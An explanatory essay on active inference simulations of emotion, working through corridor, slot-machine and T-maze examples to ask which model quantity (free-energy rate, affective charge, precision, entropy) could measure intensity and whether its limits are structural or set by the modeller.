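# Active inference simulations of emotion and what their parameters imply about intensity

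## How an active inference agent works, and what a measure of intensity must do

Active inference is a theory of perception and action from neuroscience. It describes an agent, such as an animal or a computer program, that keeps a probabilistic model of how the world produces what the agent senses. The agent uses the model to work out what is going on around it, then chooses actions that should bring outcomes it prefers or give it new information. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed the theory, and researchers have used it to simulate processes such as reading, navigation, eye movements and addiction.

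Joffily and Coricelli (2013) introduced emotion to the framework in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, where they proposed, roughly, that a feeling is good while the agent's errors are shrinking and bad while they are growing. Later modellers used other internal quantities. They mostly studied which feeling a situation produces, but each model also affects how strong a feeling can be. If a number inside the agent represents the strength of a feeling, any limit on the number also limits the feeling, so it matters whether that limit comes from the equations or from a value the modeller chose.

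### An agent in a corridor

Suppose an agent is in a corridor with a room at each end. One room contains food, but the agent can't see into either room and can enter only one. The location of the food is a hidden state, and whatever reaches the agent's senses is an observation. The probabilities that link the two make up the agent's generative model. The agent starts by giving each room a probability of 0.5 of containing the food. According to its model, a smell of food will reach the left-hand door with probability 0.8 if the food is in the left room, and with probability 0.2 if the food is in the right room and the smell has drifted. A "belief" here is a list of probabilities like these, and the mathematics doesn't require the agent to be conscious of it.

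*Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, 2026) gives the field's standard letters for the parts of such a model. A links hidden states to observations, B describes how states change under each action, C holds the preferences, D the starting beliefs, and E any habits. In the corridor, B is simple because the food stays where it is and walking left always leads to the left room.

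Now the agent smells food at the left-hand door. Bayes' rule multiplies each room's starting probability by the chance of that smell if the food is in that room, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the left room and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the right. Dividing both by their sum, 0.5, gives a revised belief of 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right.

The sum is the probability that the model assigned to the smell before it came. Its negative logarithm, −ln 0.5 or 0.693 nats, measures how poorly the model predicted the smell. (A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms.) Most papers call this quantity "surprise". Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, call it "surprisal" because they say the usual name has caused confusion with the psychological experience of surprise, which is distinct. The same caution applies to nearly every term in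 this field that sounds like a feeling.

With two rooms the sum takes a moment to compute. In a large model the number of terms can grow exponentially, so the agent works with a more tractable quantity, the variational free energy:

F = Σ q(s) [ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

Here q(s) is the agent's current belief about state s, and p(o, s) is the joint probability of the state and the observation, which in the corridor is 0.4 for one room and 0.1 for the other. F never falls below the surprisal, and it equals the surprisal when q is exactly the Bayesian answer. If the agent smells the food but keeps its old belief of 0.5 for each room, F is 0.916 nats. Revising the belief to 0.8 and 0.2 lowers F by 0.223 nats to 0.693, which is the surprisal, so no further revision can lower it.

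*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) splits F into complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is how far the belief moved from its starting point, here 0.193 nats. Accuracy is how well the new belief accounts for the smell, here −0.500. Free energy is therefore low when the new belief fits the evidence and stays close to what the agent already believed.

### Scoring what has not happened yet

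Free energy applies to an observation the agent has already made. To choose a room, the agent must also score future outcomes, which requires preferences. Active inference represents these as a second probability distribution over outcomes, in which preferred outcomes are treated as likely. Da Costa and colleagues call this an optimism bias. If the corridor agent gives food a preference probability of 0.9 and an empty room 0.1, the natural logarithms of these probabilities, −0.105 and −2.303, serve as reward and punishment. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) sets preference probabilities proportional to exp(R), where R is the reward, so the gap of 2.2 nats between food and no food is a difference in reward.

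In reinforcement learning, the more familiar way of training artificial agents, the environment supplies the rewards. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, point out that in active inference the rewards belong to the agent, which pursues the same preferences in every environment. Whoever builds a simulation still has to choose numbers for those preferences, and the 0.9 above is an arbitrary choice.

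A policy is a sequence of actions, and the corridor offers two policies of one action each. The expected free energy G scores them:

G(policy) = −(expected information gain + expected log preference)

If the agent enters the left room, it expects food with probability 0.8, so its expected log preference is 0.8 × (−0.105) + 0.2 × (−2.303) = −0.545. For the right room, the same sum gives −1.863. Entering either room reveals where the food is, so both policies have an information gain of 0.500 nats, which is all of the remaining uncertainty. G is therefore 0.044 for the left room and 1.363 for the right. Lower is better, and the gap of about 1.32 comes entirely from preferences. Other papers write the same score as risk (how far predicted outcomes stray from preferred ones) plus ambiguity (how uncertain observations would remain even if the agent knew the state). In the corridor, ambiguity is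 zero and the totals are the same.

Information affects the agent's choice when some actions reveal more than others. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, work through a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm, a loss in the other, and a separate spot where a cue shows which arm holds the reward. They set the preference weights by hand at 3 for reward, 2 for nothing and 1 for loss, and let the agent plan two moves ahead. The agent goes to the cue first with a probability of about 0.30, compared with 0.27 for either arm, even though the cue spot holds no reward.

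### From scores to choices

The last step turns scores into probabilities of acting. The rule is the softmax function, with the policy precision γ as a multiplier:

P(policy) = exp(−γ G(policy)) / Σ exp(−γ G)

where the sum runs over all policies. The fuller version in Donnarumma and colleagues adds a term for habits and a term for each policy's variational free energy. Both terms are equal for the two rooms and cancel. With two policies, only the gap in G counts, and the chance of going left is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.32 γ)).

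| Policy precision γ | Enter left | Enter right | Entropy of the choice (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.03 |

The agent's preferences and its belief about the food (0.8 for left) are the same in every row. Raising γ changes only how firmly the agent commits to the better-scoring policy, and at high values the softmax approaches a winner-take-all rule. The 0.79 at γ = 1 is close to the belief of 0.8 only by coincidence. Da Costa and colleagues interpret γ as confidence and link it to the firing of dopamine neurons.

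Some agents keep γ fixed, while others revise it, usually through its inverse, the rate parameter β. A fall in β is therefore a gain in confidence. Smith, Friston and Whyte's *Active Inference Tutorial Scripts* gives an example with five policies, one of which scores about 3 nats better than the others. γ starts at 1, again set by hand. A new observation then makes three of the four weaker policies nearly impossible. This leaves more of the probability on the policy that already scored best, and repeated updates raise γ to about 1.24. An observation that shifted probability towards poorly scoring policies would have lowered γ. Several emotion models use a signed change of this kind, called "affective charge", as their measure of feeling.

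### Valence, arousal, intensity

Valence is how good or bad a feeling is, and arousal is how activated or alert the state is. The psychologist James Russell introduced the circumplex, which maps emotions on a plane with these two axes. *Affect, desire and interpretation* gives one example for each quarter of the plane: excited anticipation (positive valence, high arousal), relaxed happiness (positive, low), anxiety (negative, high), and depression or despair (negative, low).

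Intensity is how strong a feeling is, whatever its kind, and neither axis can simply replace it. Despair, for example, is low in arousal, yet few people would call it a weak feeling. The literature does not always separate arousal from intensity. *Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference* (2025) defines arousal by the "uncertainty and intensity" of an agent's evaluations of itself. Because this definition combines both in a single number, we can't use that number to tell whether an uncertain agent feels strongly or weakly.

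The absolute value of valence looks like a better proxy for intensity, but it needs a zero point. *The Algorithmic Agent Perspective and Computational Neuropsychiatry* treats valence as the output of an agent's objective function. It requires only that valence be a number in some interval, and says the difference between "negative" and "less positive" is unimportant. That may be enough for ranking states, but measuring intensity as distance from neutral requires a defined neutral point.

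### The candidates

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, trace how modellers' measures of emotion changed. Early work tied valence first to the rate of change of free energy and then to changes in confidence. A later model by Pattisapu and colleagues defined valence as the difference between the utility an agent gets and the utility it expected, and added arousal, defined as the entropy of the agent's beliefs. Other models represent the agent's own feeling as a hidden state, which the agent has to infer just as it infers the location of food. Together with policy precision itself and distance on the circumplex, these make seven quantities that could represent intensity.

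| Candidate | What it is | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of free energy | How fast F falls or rises | A fall of 0.22 nats in one revision of belief |
| Affective charge | Signed update to confidence in the action model | Positive whenever an observation raises γ |
| Policy precision | The multiplier γ | 1, unless the modeller chooses otherwise |
| Probability of a valence state | How likely the agent thinks it is that it is in a good (or bad) state | None: this agent has no such state |
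| Utility surprise | Log preference of the actual outcome minus the expected log preference | +0.44 on finding food in the left room, −1.76 on finding none |
| Entropy | Uncertainty of the agent's belief | 0.69 nats before the smell, 0.50 after |
| Distance on the circumplex | Length of the line from the centre to the point for valence and arousal | Depends on where the modeller puts the centre |

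The candidate measures of intensity do not rise and fall together. When the agent smells food, free energy and entropy both fall. If intensity is arousal, and arousal is entropy, the agent feels less strongly than before. But if intensity is the speed at which free energy falls, the agent feels more strongly than at any earlier point in the episode. Choosing among the measures therefore requires criteria.

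### Four tests

**The degrees test** requires a measure of intensity to vary with how strong a feeling is, among feelings of the same kind. A model that only sorts states into "sad" and "angry" fails. Most of the seven candidates pass easily because they are continuous numbers, so passing is weak evidence that a candidate measures intensity.

The **units test** requires that the measure not change when someone makes a different but equally good choice of scale. Converting between units of information is easy (0.22 nats is 0.32 bits), but time is harder to handle because a rate depends on what counts as one step. In the model of Pattisapu and colleagues, steps have no particular duration. Schumann and colleagues adapted that model to simulated cars that move in steps of fixed duration, and divided valence by that duration so that the emotion would not depend on it.

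The problem is hardest for preferences. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that a standard utility function is unique only up to an affine transformation, so multiplying it by a positive constant or adding a constant changes no choice. The strength of a preference therefore has meaning only relative to the same agent's other preferences, and comparing two agents requires some further structure that puts them on a common scale. Log preferences have the same problem, since in the corridor doubling their gap and halving γ changes no choice.

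**The confidence test.** Several candidates measure, or may measure, how sure the agent is, which is different from how strongly it feels. A person can be certain of a mild liking for tea, or be in agony and have no idea what to do. The distinction is clearest in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (Shah and Pashea, 2026), where an agent plays an investment game with four partners and keeps a separate confidence estimate for each. A partner who reliably cheats is easy to predict, so the agent's confidence in its model of that partner can rise while its payoffs fall. The paper states that its "affective precision" refers to confidence in using a partner model and not to felt valence. Other papers are less explicit, so their quantities need to be checked too. The probability of a valence state, for example, may well measure confidence rather than intensity, since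 an agent may be 99 per cent sure that it is slightly content.

**The report test.** A measure of intensity should be connected to what people say they feel. Schumann and colleagues simulated 128 encounters in each of two traffic situations, half of them with a second driver who swerved into the lane or ignored a give-way sign. As a collision became more likely, modelled arousal rose and valence fell, and they compared these curves with emotions reported in similar scenarios. The comparison supports the direction of the signals, but it does not show that a person whose simulated arousal is twice as high feels twice as much, or even noticeably more. A stricter test would have people rate their feelings moment by moment and check whether the size of the modelled quantity predicts the size of the rating.

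### Structural limits and set limits

Each candidate also has a range, and the range can have two quite different origins.

A structural limit follows from a model's equations, whatever numbers the modeller puts in. For example, the entropy of a belief about two rooms can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whatever the smells or preferences. Schumann and colleagues define arousal as the entropy of a two-way question (will there be a collision or not?), so they give its range as 0 to ln 2. Their printed formula also includes a factor of one half, which would lower the maximum to 0.35 nats, but that limit would still be structural. A structural limit can also apply at only one end of the range. In models with discrete observations, like the corridor, surprisal has a minimum of zero, when the agent fully expected what it sensed, but no maximum, because the probability of an observation can be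 arbitrarily close to zero.

A structural limit follows from the equation, but its value still depends on the size of the model. The agent in Shah and Pashea has six levels of investment and plans four moves ahead, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 policies for each of four partners, or 5,184 in all. The entropy of its choice therefore cannot exceed ln 5,184, about 8.55 nats. If the agent planned five moves ahead, the limit would be about 10.3 nats.

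A set limit exists only because the modeller picked a particular number or grid of values. If the corridor agent may choose β only from 0.5, 1 and 2, its γ lies between 0.5 and 2, and its chance of going left lies between 0.66 and 0.93. The maximum of 0.93 comes from the grid, but a reader who saw only the output might take it for a limit on all such agents. Preferences also set limits, though less visibly. With the preference for food set at 0.9, the worst disappointment possible for the agent in the left room is a utility surprise of −1.76. With the preference at 0.99, it is −3.68, even though the corridor and the agent's belief are the same.

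The difference matters because Shulman and Bostrom suggest, in a proposal they label as speculative, that engineered minds could have pleasures and pains beyond the human range. An animal caught in a fire can lose all its remaining chances to reproduce within moments, while no single meal has as much at stake per second, so natural selection may have favoured pain that is more intense than pleasure. A designer would not face this pressure and could make pleasures as intense as the worst pains, or perhaps make either more intense still. The argument depends on intensity corresponding to the strength of the behavioural response, which is close to using policy precision as the measure of intensity. Shulman and Bostrom also consider a possible maximum, a state that takes up the whole of a mind's attention, and reply that a larger mind could plausibly contain more of it. The entropy ceiling is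 similar, since it is fixed for a given model and higher for a larger one. Nobody built the emotion simulations to test these ideas. *Simulating Emotions* sets out to model how an agent acquires emotion concepts, and Schumann and colleagues wanted a better model of drivers. A ceiling in one of these programs is first a property of the program, and it bears on what other minds could feel only to the extent that the quantity it limits passes the four tests.

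## Valence as the speed at which free energy falls

When the corridor agent smells food and revises its belief, its free energy falls by 0.22 nats. Joffily and Coricelli define the agent's valence as the speed of such a fall, or −F′(t), where F′(t) is the rate at which free energy changes over time. Valence is therefore positive when free energy falls and zero when it stays constant.

Defining valence as the speed at which free energy falls gives it a natural neutral point, which the level of error would not provide. Fernandez Velasco and Loev (2020), in *Affective experience in the predictive mind*, point out that some error accompanies all mental processing. If error itself felt bad, every state would feel bad to some degree. A threshold for acceptable error would solve this, but researchers would then have to justify where they set it. Van de Cruys (2017), in *Affective Value in the Predictive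 Mind*, adds that a large error can come with positive feeling as long as the error is shrinking.

### Six emotions from two derivatives

Valence alone can't distinguish hope from happiness, so Joffily and Coricelli also use the second derivative, F″, which shows whether the change in free energy is speeding up or slowing down. They compare F′ to velocity and F″ to acceleration.

| Emotion | Free energy | F′ | F″ |
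|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | Falling faster and faster | Negative | Negative |
| Happiness | Falling more and more slowly | Negative | Positive |
| Fear | Rising faster and faster | Positive | Positive |
| Unhappiness | Rising more and more slowly | Positive | Negative |
| Relief | Has just turned from rising to falling | Just below zero | Negative |
| Disappointment | Has just turned from falling to rising | Just above zero | Positive |
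| Neutral surprise | Constant, at a high or low level | Zero | Zero |

In the table, hope and fear concern the future because an accelerating change in free energy suggests that more change is coming in the same direction, while happiness and unhappiness occur when the change is nearly over. Older theories separate these emotions by certainty, which plays no part in the table. In those theories, a passenger hopes the train will be on time while she is unsure, and is happy once she knows that it is.

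The paper has no separate measure of intensity, but it describes the valences in the most changeable part of its simulation as "more intense", which suggests the size of F′ as the measure. If so, the table has some odd consequences. Hope and fear can only grow stronger while they last, because the signs that define them also increase the size of F′, while happiness and unhappiness can only fade. Relief and disappointment are always faint on a smooth curve, since F′ has to pass through zero to change sign, yet someone who has just learned that a tumour is benign probably feels strong relief. A model that moves in separate trials avoids this last problem, because free energy can jump from one trial to the next.

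### The slot machine

The simulated task is a slot machine that pays either $1 or nothing. Two agents watch the same 320 outcomes and estimate the chance of a payout, without choosing anything. For the first 100 trials the true chance is 0.5. Over the next 120 it switches between 0.9 and 0.1 every 20 trials, and the last 100 trials repeat the first 100 outcomes in the same order.

The first agent uses an existing model by Mathys and colleagues to estimate the machine's tendency to pay and how quickly that tendency is changing (its volatility). The second agent assumes that the tendency never changes, and relies on valence to compensate when it does.

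After each outcome, the second agent moves its estimate by its prediction error multiplied by σ, the variance of its belief about the machine. The variance therefore acts as the learning rate. For example, if the agent puts the chance of a payout at 0.5 and then sees one, it revises the chance to 0.56 when σ is 0.5 and to 0.62 when σ is 1 (the estimate moves on a log-odds scale). Valence changes the variance before the next outcome arrives:

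ln σ̂ = ln σ + λF′ − τ

Here σ̂ is the adjusted variance, F′ is the change in free energy since the previous trial, λ is the agent's sensitivity to valence, and τ is a constant that Joffily and Coricelli call mood. With λ at 0.8, a rise of 1 nat in free energy multiplies the variance by about 2.2, and a fall of 1 nat multiplies it by 0.45. Negative valence therefore makes the agent learn faster. The reasoning is that growing error suggests the world has changed, so recent evidence should count more than old evidence.

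With λ and τ both at zero, the agent's variance shrinks towards zero, its estimate settles at 0.5, and it misses the swings in the middle stage. Setting τ to −0.13 adds about 14 per cent to the variance on every trial, which lets the agent follow the swings much as the first agent does. Adding valence, with λ at 0.8, makes the estimate move faster and brings it closer to the true chance. The variance fluctuates in the volatile stage and then returns to a fairly stable baseline. The first agent, by contrast, is less stable in the last stage than in the first, even though the outcomes are identical.

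These results show that valence can replace an explicit estimate of volatility, using two hidden states and two parameters instead of the first agent's three of each. They don't show that valence works better, because the paper compares the agents by plotting their estimates, gives no accuracy score, and uses parameter values that the modellers chose.

In a further 100 runs, with λ at 0.4, Joffily and Coricelli measured the variance just after each emotion. After hope or fear, it averaged 0.68 in the stable stages and 1.07 in the volatile one. After happiness or unhappiness, it averaged 0.58 in the stable stages and 0.69 in the volatile one. This agrees with the older view that hope and fear accompany uncertainty. However, the learning rule may account for part of the difference, because they measured the variance after valence had already changed it.

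Valence in this model doesn't depend on whether the agent wins money, because free energy depends only on how well the agent predicted the outcome. If we swap every $1 for $0 and every $0 for $1, the equations give the same valence on every trial.

Joffily and Coricelli account for wants with a model that has several levels, each with its own free energy and valence. When a pedestrian sees a cyclist about to hit her, the bicycle moves as she expects, so valence is positive at the level that predicts physical motion. Valence is negative at a more abstract level, where she expects to walk down the street unhurt. This explains how an expected event can feel bad, but it leaves intensity undefined for the person as a whole, because there is no rule for combining levels. If we added the valences, great joy at one level and great distress at another could cancel out and imply indifference. Joffily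 and Coricelli offer only the intuition that felt valence follows the higher levels more closely.

### Momentary and total valence

A simple example shows how large this kind of valence can get. Suppose an agent has a single prediction error e, such as the gap between the temperature it expects and the temperature it senses. It weights the error by a precision Π, which is how reliable it takes the signal to be (and is separate from the policy precision γ). With Gaussian probabilities and constant terms left out, free energy is

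F = ½Πe²

Let the agent reduce its error in proportion to the slope of F, with a constant k setting the speed. The error then changes at the rate e′ = −kΠe, which is exponential decay at rate kΠ. Differentiating F gives the valence at each moment:

−F′ = −Πe × e′ = kΠ²e²

To get the total over a full correction, we integrate this from the starting error e₀ until the error is gone:

∫ kΠ²e₀² exp(−2kΠt) dt = ½Πe₀²

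The speed k cancels out. The table uses Π = 1 and e₀ = 2.

| k (per second) | Valence at the start (nats per second) | Time for F to halve (seconds) | Total valence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.069 | 2 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.0069 | 2 |

Momentary valence has no structural limit, since a larger k always raises it. Any maximum must come from the hardware or from the value of k that the modeller picks. But the total valence from a correction can't exceed the free energy the agent started with, however fast it corrects itself, so a larger starting error allows more good feeling in total.

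Doubling the precision Π doubles the total fall in free energy and quadruples the initial valence. An agent that trusts its senses more therefore has a stronger feeling about the same error.

Van de Cruys makes a similar point about food, whose reward value depends on how hungry the eater was. He also cites an experiment by Schouppe and colleagues with Stroop stimuli, in which a colour word may appear in ink of a different colour. People found the mismatched words unpleasant, but felt more positive after solving them than after solving the matching ones. This fits the idea that a larger initial error allows a larger reward. We can't tell from this result whether the feeling depends on how fast the error falls at each moment or how far it falls in total, because a larger initial error raises both.

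The cap on total valence follows from a more general rule. Over any period, total valence equals free energy at the start minus free energy at the end, whatever happened in between. If an agent's free energy stays within fixed bounds, its average valence must therefore approach zero over a long life, with each good period offset by an earlier or later bad one.

In models with discrete observations, such as the slot machine, free energy can't go below zero, so the most it can fall in one trial is its current value. It can rise by any amount, so there is a limit to how positive valence can be in the next trial but not to how negative it can be.

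Momentary valence also fails the units test unless the unit of time is fixed, since two nats per second is 120 nats per minute. Changing the unit doesn't affect the ratio between two of an agent's feelings, so we can still compare them, and the total in nats stays the same. Comparing different agents is harder. If we run the same program on a computer ten times as fast, its valence per step is unchanged but its valence per second is ten times higher. Dividing by the length of the step, as Schumann and colleagues do for a later measure, fixes the unit but doesn't settle whether to measure time by the agent's clock or an external one.

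### The steady bad state

The main objection to the account is that it gives a steady bad state no valence. Suppose someone's pain rises to a severe level and stays there for a month. Once free energy stops rising, F′ is zero, so the account puts the intensity of the feeling at zero too. Joffily and Coricelli accept this implication, since they say a neutral state may involve high surprise as well as low.

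Van de Cruys argues that pain never becomes an expected state at every level of the brain's model, even when the person fully expects it, because tissue damage violates the body's expectation of staying intact. This explains why the error stays high, but a rate-based measure of valence is still zero whenever the error is constant. Real pain may throb, but then each easing adds as much positive valence as the previous worsening took away.

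A better defence compares the rate with what the agent expected. Van de Cruys takes this idea from the psychologists Carver and Scheier, and suggests that intense emotional episodes come from unexpected changes in error. *Losing Ourselves*, a paper on depersonalisation and meditation, likewise describes an agent that checks whether it is reducing error faster or more slowly than it expected. If the patient expects her free energy to fall by 0.5 nats a day and it doesn't fall, her valence is −0.5 nats a day for as long as the expectation lasts. Lifetime valence then no longer has to average zero. But once she gives up expecting to improve, her valence returns to zero, so this defence fails for hopeless misery, which the account needs to cover.

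Fernandez Velasco and Loev go further and define valence as the expected rate itself, and intensity as the size of that rate. On the standard view in their field, people consciously experience the brain's predictions and not its errors, so they could feel a predicted rate of error reduction but not the raw rate. A patient who expects to get worse would then feel bad even while her error is constant. *How mood tunes prediction*, a paper on major depression, similarly bases mood on how a person expects free energy to change. But after a month without change, the patient should learn to expect no change, so lasting misery requires a pessimism that evidence doesn't correct. This is plausible in depression but less so for a broken hip. Defining valence as an expected rate also removes the cap on total valence, since an agent can keep expecting a large fall in free energy that never comes.

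The original model has one lasting feeling, the mood constant τ, and Joffily and Coricelli connect low values of it with depression. But the modeller sets τ independently of free energy, and so also fixes how deep a lasting low mood can be.

Later authors sometimes change the original signs. In *Born to act*, valence is positive when error reduction speeds up and negative when it slows down. In the Gaussian example, error reduction slows from the start, so by this rule the agent would feel bad throughout, whereas the same curve counts as happiness in the original table.

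### Action and arousal

Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Deeply Felt Affect*, objected that the account does not formally link valence to action. In the slot machine simulation, valence changes how fast the agent learns, but the agent only observes. Choosing a policy requires expected free energy, which the definition of valence leaves out, so nothing in the equations makes the agent approach or flee, however strong the feeling. This matters for intensity because strong feelings usually motivate strongly, as Fernandez Velasco and Loev note, though they also mention exceptions, such as the heavy smoker who is driven to smoke cigarettes that feel unpleasant.

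Pattisapu, Verbelen and colleagues (2024), in *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion*, criticize the account for merging valence with arousal, because it derives every emotion from free energy and its derivatives. They also get the learning rule backwards, saying that positive valence speeds learning up. The sign of the second derivative doesn't track arousal. It separates hope from the calmer state of happiness, but it is opposite for hope and fear, which are both aroused states. In both, valence is growing in size. If arousal were defined as that growth, it would depend entirely on how valence changes, so the model could not represent an agent that stays highly alert while feeling neither good nor bad.

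## Affective charge in a simulated rat

Hesp and colleagues link feeling to action through the agent's plans. Their simulated rat, placed in a maze, tracks how well its plans fit what it observes. It uses this record to infer whether it is in a good or a bad state, and affective charge connects the plans to that inferred state. The inferred state then changes how firmly the rat commits to its plans in the next trial.

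### Plans before and after the evidence

The agent holds two sets of beliefs about which policy to follow, one from before an observation and one from after it:

π₀ = softmax(ln E − γG)

π = softmax(ln E − γG − F)

The letters mean the same as before, with E for habits, and each policy has its own G and F. Policies lead the agent to expect different sensations, so an observation can fit one policy better than another. A policy that fits the observation badly has a high F.

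Affective charge compares the two sets of beliefs:

AC = (π₀ − π) · G

The dot means multiplying each policy's change in probability by its G and adding the results. This equals the average G under the old beliefs minus the average under the new ones. Since a low G is good, charge is positive when the evidence moves the agent towards policies that already scored well.

Suppose an agent has two policies with G = (2, 4), equal habits and γ = 1. An observation may support the better policy, with F = (0, 2), or count against it, with F = (2, 0).

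| | Before the evidence | After supporting evidence | After contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the first policy | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.500 |
| Belief in the second policy | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.500 |
| Average G | 2.24 | 2.04 | 3.00 |
| Affective charge | | +0.20 | −0.76 |

The evidence is equally strong in both cases, since 2 nats means that the observation is about 7.4 times as probable under one policy as under the other, but the contrary evidence produces nearly four times as much charge. The agent had already given the first policy a probability of 0.88, which left much more room for it to fall than to rise. At γ = 0.1, where the agent starts almost undecided, the charges are much closer in size, at +0.70 and −0.82. The agent can therefore react more strongly to bad news than to good news even though the modeller has given it no special aversion to losses.

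The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far a belief has moved, is 0.07 nats for the supporting evidence and 0.43 nats for the contrary evidence. It can't be negative, so it doesn't distinguish good news from bad. Hesp and colleagues present affective charge as a way to give such divergences a sign.

The sign convention for AC varies within their paper. When AC is prior minus posterior, as above, a positive charge always means a gain in confidence. The tutorial code by Smith and colleagues uses the same sign for this quantity, under the name "expected free energy prediction error".

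### How charge changes confidence

The agent uses charge to revise β, the inverse of γ. When the revision has settled,

β = β₀ − AC

where β₀ is the value at the start. A positive charge lowers β and so raises γ. If our agent made the whole correction at once, the supporting evidence would raise γ from 1 to 1.25, and the contrary evidence would lower it to 0.57.

The code by Smith and colleagues updates β more gradually. It moves β halfway to its target, recalculates both sets of policy beliefs with the new γ, and repeats this 16 times. Charge changes along the way because it depends on γ. With this method, our example settles at a charge of +0.15 (γ = 1.17) for the supporting evidence and −0.92 (γ = 0.52) for the contrary evidence. In the tutorial's own example with five policies, charge is 0.36 in the first round and 0.19 in the last, so the charge for the same event differs by a factor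 of almost two depending on the round in which we read it. Using charge to measure intensity therefore requires choosing a fixed round first.

### From charge to a valence state

Hesp and colleagues model valence as a hidden state, distinct from both charge and precision. Charge is evidence about valence, just as the smell in the corridor was evidence about the food. But the definition of charge has led later authors to treat it as the feeling itself. Pattisapu and colleagues write that Hesp's group defined valence as changes in the expected precision of the action model. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) likewise describes the model as identifying valence with changes in confidence.

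The hidden state, which is either positive or negative, belongs to a second, slower level of the generative model, above the level that plans. During a trial, the agent uses the lower level to observe, plan and act. When the trial ends, the lower level passes its charge to the higher level as evidence for the state of the same sign. At the start of the next trial, the higher level sends back a prior on precision, so an agent that infers it is in the positive state begins with more confidence in its plans.

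Suppose the positive state sets β to 0.5 and the negative state sets it to 2, and the agent averages the two values, weighted by the probability of each state. If it is 90 per cent sure that its state is positive, it starts the trial with β = 0.65, or γ = 1.54. It then prefers the better of our example's two policies with a probability of 0.96. If it is only 20 per cent sure, it starts with γ = 0.59, and the probability falls to 0.76. The agent becomes more hesitant before it has observed anything in the new trial. Hesp and colleagues regard this advance adjustment as the main benefit of representing valence, and describe it as a kind of internal action.

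The two levels also differ in duration, since charge applies to one observation while the belief about the valence state carries over from trial to trial. *The Role of Valence and Meta-awareness in Mirror Self-recognition* (Bauermeister and Lanillos, 2022) reuses the valence state in another simulation and gives its transition probabilities. In the agent's model, a positive state has a 0.8 probability of continuing into the next trial, and a negative state has a 0.7 probability.

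We can use these numbers to ask what happens to the steady bad state, which had zero valence in the model by Joffily and Coricelli. If p is the agent's current probability that its state is positive, its expectation for the next trial is

0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

Suppose a run of bad trials has brought p down to 0.1, and charge is zero from then on. If nothing else informs the higher level, each trial halves the remaining distance to 0.6, so p rises to 0.35 after one trial, 0.48 after two and 0.54 after three. A bad state can therefore outlast the event that caused it, which the older model did not allow, but it fades unless negative charges keep arriving. The speed of recovery depends on the transition probabilities. With 0.99 in place of 0.7, the bad state would last much longer.

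Imagination may help sustain a mood. In *Sophisticated Affective Inference*, Hesp, Tschantz and colleagues (2020) simulated an agent that searches through a tree of possible futures and considers how each outcome would change its later beliefs. What it imagines changes its affective state. The agent could ruminate on a situation until unlikely but aversive outcomes came up in the search, and certain parameter settings produced dynamics that the paper compares to anxiety. The model can therefore produce distress without new bad events, although how readily it does so depends on settings that the modellers control.

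### The rat in the T-maze

The main simulation by Hesp and colleagues runs for 64 trials in a T-shaped maze like the one in van Oostrum and colleagues. One arm has food, the other gives a painful shock, and a cue shows which arm has the food. The rat can check the cue and then enter the arm with the food, or save a move by going straight to an arm. Skipping the cue is the better policy only if the rat already knows where the food is.

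The food stays on the left for the first 32 trials, so a rat that carries information from trial to trial can learn to do without the cue. From trial 33 on, the food is on the right, and the rat gets no warning of the change.

At first the rat checks the cue and infers a negative state, which Hesp and colleagues label anxiety. It infers the positive state from around trial 12, but does not start taking the shortcut until around trial 16.

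On trial 33 the confident rat runs left and gets a shock. This is the only trial on which the evidence does not shift its beliefs to the best policy. The rat returns to the negative state and starts checking the cue again. About 15 trials after the move, it is back in the positive state, and after about 22 it takes shortcuts again, this time to the right. Both recoveries take longer than the original learning did, as one might expect when the rat has to overcome what it learned before.

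The rat's states seem more reasonable as confidence and doubt than as good and bad feelings. In each of the first dozen trials, the rat's beliefs converge on the best policy once it has seen the evidence. The cue shows it where to go, and it can eat without risking a shock. It still counts as being in a negative state because it is unsure what to do before each trial. A real rat in this position might well be anxious, but it might also enjoy its food, and the model does not represent that enjoyment separately.

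The experiment also can't show whether real rats feel this way. Hesp and colleagues claim only face validity for it and leave fitting the model to behaviour and brain activity for later work.

### The rat without a higher level

To find out what the valence state contributes, Hesp and colleagues ran the same maze with a rat that lacked the higher affective level. When the food moved, this rat kept to its old plan for three trials and then showed avoidance for eight. Its charges were larger than the affective rat's and kept recurring.

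Without a valence state, the rat can still revise its confidence at the lower level within a trial, but it doesn't carry lower confidence into the next one, so it can be overconfident repeatedly. The affective rat starts the next trial less confident, and by going to the cue it avoids much of the evidence that would contradict its plans.

Lower confidence can also reduce charge directly, but only when the contrary evidence is strong. The table again uses the policies with G = (2, 4) and shows the charge from a single update as the agent's confidence before the observation varies.

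| Starting γ | Supporting evidence, 2 nats | Contrary evidence, 2 nats | Contrary evidence, 6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.44 | −0.92 | −1.45 |
| 1 | +0.20 | −0.76 | −1.73 |
| 2 | +0.03 | −0.20 | −1.73 |

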